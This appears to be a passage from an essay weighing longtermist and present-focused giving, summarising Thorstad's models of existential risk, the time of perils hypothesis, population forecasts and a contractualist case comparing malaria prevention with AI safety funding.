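Refuges are hard to justify by the present lives they would save. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill everyone except 10,000 people in a sealed shelter. The shelter would save 100 present lives in expectation. Malaria charities could save as many for $450,000, which is less than the shelter would cost to build and staff. A longtermist would compare the shelter's cost with a 1% chance of saving the whole human future.

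Other preparations for recovery appeal to both kinds of donor. Growing food with little sunlight could keep billions of people alive through a nuclear winter, and one of Alexander's readers thought this work was very cost-effective even in the short term. The two kinds of donor disagree about preparations that protect only the last few survivors.

Valuing future people can also weaken the case for preventing extinction. Another reader observed that someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might see little good in preventing a deadly pandemic for the sake of later generations. A donor who counts only people alive today would not have this reason for doubt.

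### How later risks cancel the gain

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that, for a longtermist, reducing the danger to humanity often does not become more important as the danger grows, though it seems obvious that it would. He doubts the high published estimates of existential risk, but accepts them here to see what follows.

He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and in each century there is the same chance, r, that humanity goes extinct. People get a century's value only if they survive it, so the expected value of the future is:

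v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's value and then faces the same future again from the start, which together come to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore:

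f × r × (v / r) = f × v

In this model, the benefit of removing a given fraction of the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. Removing a tenth of a 2% risk raises it by only 0.2 points, but survival is then worth 50 centuries. Both actions add a tenth of a century. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less time before the next catastrophe, and the two effects cancel exactly.

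Reducing risk by one percentage point adds less time to humanity's expected future when the risk is high. It adds a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, compared with half a century if the risk is 2%.

Thorstad tries several ways to recover the larger estimates. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds half of the present century's value when the risk is 20%, but five times that value when the risk is 2%. Pessimism therefore weakens the case more than it did before. Lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth, which no known project could do, still adds only about 0.56 of the present century's value if the risk starts at 20%.

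Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects similarly to Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive on Earth for a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million in every century, far lower than Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

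### What is left of the longtermist case

Even if the risk stays high, surviving this century would add a great deal of human life. If the population stays at 8.2 billion, people live a total of 820 billion years each century. If the risk stays at Ord's one in six per century, surviving this one adds an average of six centuries, or about 4.9 trillion years of life. The people alive today have about 330 billion years left, so counting future people makes survival about 15 times as valuable as counting only people alive now. That is at the low end of the range Todd gave for making existential risk the top priority.

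Thorstad adds a correction for background risk. Making AI safer doesn't reduce the risk from pandemics or nuclear war, so the gain is f × v multiplied by AI's share of the total risk. In Ord's estimates, AI accounts for 60% of the total risk and engineered pandemics for 20%. The table applies these shares to Lifland's tractability assumptions for AI and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's for pandemics.

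| Use of $1 billion | Years of life saved, present people only | Years of life, with future people and a constant one-in-six risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention | 13 million | 13 million, before any descendants |
| AI safety, removing 0.33% of AI risk | 110 million | 1.6 billion |
| Pandemic prevention, removing 0.004% of pandemic risk | 440,000 | 6.6 million |

Counting future people raises AI safety's advantage over malaria prevention from about 8 times to about 120 times. It also raises pandemic prevention from a thirtieth of malaria prevention's value to half of it, which isn't enough to change the donor's choice. So longtermism still matters when the risk stays high, but it no longer outweighs every disagreement about what money can achieve.

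Thorstad gets a worse result for pandemics because he uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of the danger, which are lower than Ord's. Using their highest estimate of the risk, they calculated that preventing biological catastrophes could save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. If the risk from all causes is 20% a century and the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for global health.

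### If the danger ends

The gain becomes far larger if the time of perils hypothesis is right and the risk later falls to a very low level. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries, and that the safe future after it is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part is at most f × v. The second part is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of reaching safety. It can be enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny.

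Thorstad considers an action that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth. If there are two dangerous centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, the action is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the action is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 1% a century, the action's value falls from 16 centuries to 1.6.

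He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

When the danger lasts only one century, the second part of the formula is proportional to r, so a higher risk again makes prevention more valuable. The table shows the effect of removing 1% of this century's risk, assuming that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive.

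| Risk this century | Present lives saved | Centuries gained if the risk never falls | Centuries gained if it falls to 0.1% next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 million | 0.01 | 2 |
| 2% | 1.6 million | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.2% | 160,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Higher risk always gives a donor who counts only present people more reason to act, but it gives a longtermist more reason only if the danger will soon be over. A forecast of catastrophe within decades therefore strengthens the longtermist case much less than it seems to, unless there is also reason to expect safety afterwards.

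Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall weak. Pessimists say that risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will be even more powerful. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad questions how much difference that could make. One form of wisdom would be countries acting together for humanity's sake. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by no more than 20, and risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

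He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas people in the field mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

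People worried about AI would most naturally argue that a superintelligent AI, if successfully aligned, might manage all the other risks and so end the time of perils within years of its arrival. Thorstad mentions this idea in a footnote but sets it aside as too large for the paper. His objections to the arguments from wisdom and economic growth don't apply to it, so he leaves the main question open for the many people who think most of the risk comes from AI.

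Longtermists still have to show that the future would be safe if we survived the arrival of superintelligence. The danger from building it may well be over once someone has done it safely, but nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would remain dangerous unless the AI controlled them. An AI or a government with that much control could also make bad values permanent, which is the outcome MacAskill fears. Longtermists therefore need to care more about who would hold such power than do people who only want to survive the next few decades.

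### How much the future grows

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends Thorstad's model for Rethink Priorities by working in years and allowing an action's effects to wear off. In one set of results, an action lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. These are some of the gains, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023:

| What happens to risk | What happens to each year's value | Gain |
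|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Stays constant | About 4 hours |
| Falls after a time of perils | Stays constant | About 3 days |
| Falls after a time of perils | Grows with the cube of time, as if people settled space | About 55,000 years |

Ending the danger multiplies the gain by about 18, and adding rapid growth multiplies it by a further six million. So the time of perils alone does not produce astronomical numbers, and anyone who relies on those numbers also has to believe in something like space settlement.

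In the same model, a second dangerous period, perhaps from a later technology or hostile aliens, lowers the gain by only about a fifth. That is reassuring for longtermists who doubt that AI will be the last great danger. Muñoz Morán is more sceptical about how long an action's effects last, and suggests that few actions will reduce risk for more than 50 years, since political or technological changes tend to undo their effects.

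The speed of settlement also matters. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared a $1 million grant to prevent extinction with the same grant to global health, assuming that people will spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The grant to prevent extinction did more good if the risk stayed below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad assumed that each new colony would need a thousand years to fill up before sending out settlers, the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

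### How many people there will be

All these calculations assume that later centuries will be full of people, but demographers are less sure. Women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and birth rates are falling almost everywhere else. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people remain to be born, even without a catastrophe, compared with Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16.

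Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population models to ask what a philanthropist should fund if future people count as much as present ones. They find that some other ways of helping people also have lasting benefits and are at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction. For instance, wars and famines might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

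Bostrom assumes in his figures that the Earth stays full, so survivors of a disaster would eventually replace the dead. But if the number of births depends on how many children people want, a population that loses a tenth of its members may remain a tenth smaller in every later generation. Parfit's two wars would then be much closer in how bad they are, because the war that kills 99% of people would also prevent about 99% of future births.

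The same reasoning changes the comparison with malaria. If 25 billion people are still to be born, there are about three future people for each person alive today. Counting them raises the loss from extinction about fourfold, from 8.2 billion lives to about 33 billion. But a child saved from malaria may have descendants too, about three if the child is typical, so the value of saving the child also rises about fourfold. A longtermist who accepts this forecast therefore faces roughly the same comparison as someone who counts only present people.

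The weak point is the forecast, which extends centuries ahead. Religious groups with large families might grow until they reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children often don't copy their parents' family size, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. He accepts that the models may be wrong.

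Even a small chance that the forecast is wrong greatly raises the expected number of future lives. A 1% chance that 8.2 billion people will live on Earth in every century for a million years adds about 820 billion expected lives, more than 30 times the 25 billion in the forecast. This argument works only if the risk of extinction also falls very low, so it again depends on the time of perils. AI also makes the forecast less reliable because, as Thorstad notes, digital minds could far outnumber human ones and wouldn't follow human birth rates.

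### The contractualist case for bed nets

The arguments so far add up benefits to different people. In an essay for Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author consider contractualism, a moral theory that mostly rules this out. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if you can't justify it to each person it affects. Scanlon imagines a technician getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. On this view, you should interrupt it however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

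Fischer and his co-author apply this to risk. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to the other 200. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, compared with half a life for helping Amy. But on the version of contractualism they favour, a person's claim depends on how much you can improve that person's own prospects, so Amy probably comes first.

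Malaria prevention resembles helping Amy. By GiveWell's figures for Nigeria, $3,000 treats about 500 children and saves one, which lowers each child's chance of dying by about 0.2 percentage points. At Lifland's rate for AI safety, $3,000 lowers each person's chance of dying by about one in a billion. Each child's claim is therefore about two million times as strong as anyone's claim to the safety research. Counting future generations doesn't close this gap, because any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist and so has almost no claim.

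Fischer and his co-author admit that the verdict could change. If extinction from AI is likely enough, near enough to kill people now alive, and easy enough to prevent, then preventing it "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". They doubt that most people should accept all three conditions. For a contractualist, then, a near date makes longtermism unnecessary, and existential risk could not come first without one.

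But the comparison depends on the size of the donation. A fund that spent $1 billion on AI safety at Lifland's rate would lower everyone's risk by about 0.03 points, so a child's claim to malaria medicine would be only about six times as strong as each person's claim to the research. At $6 billion, the claims would be about equal, and the research would help eight billion people. A contractualist might therefore tell each of two million small donors to buy malaria medicine but tell a single fund with the same total to pay for safety research, and it is hard to see why pooling the money should change what is right.

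In Amy's case, following the theory also means giving up two expected lives to save half of one. If people followed it whenever such choices arose, many more would die. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that it is sometimes right to protect many people from a small risk of serious harm. Someone who agrees with him can add up the risks to eight billion living people without giving any weight to the unborn.
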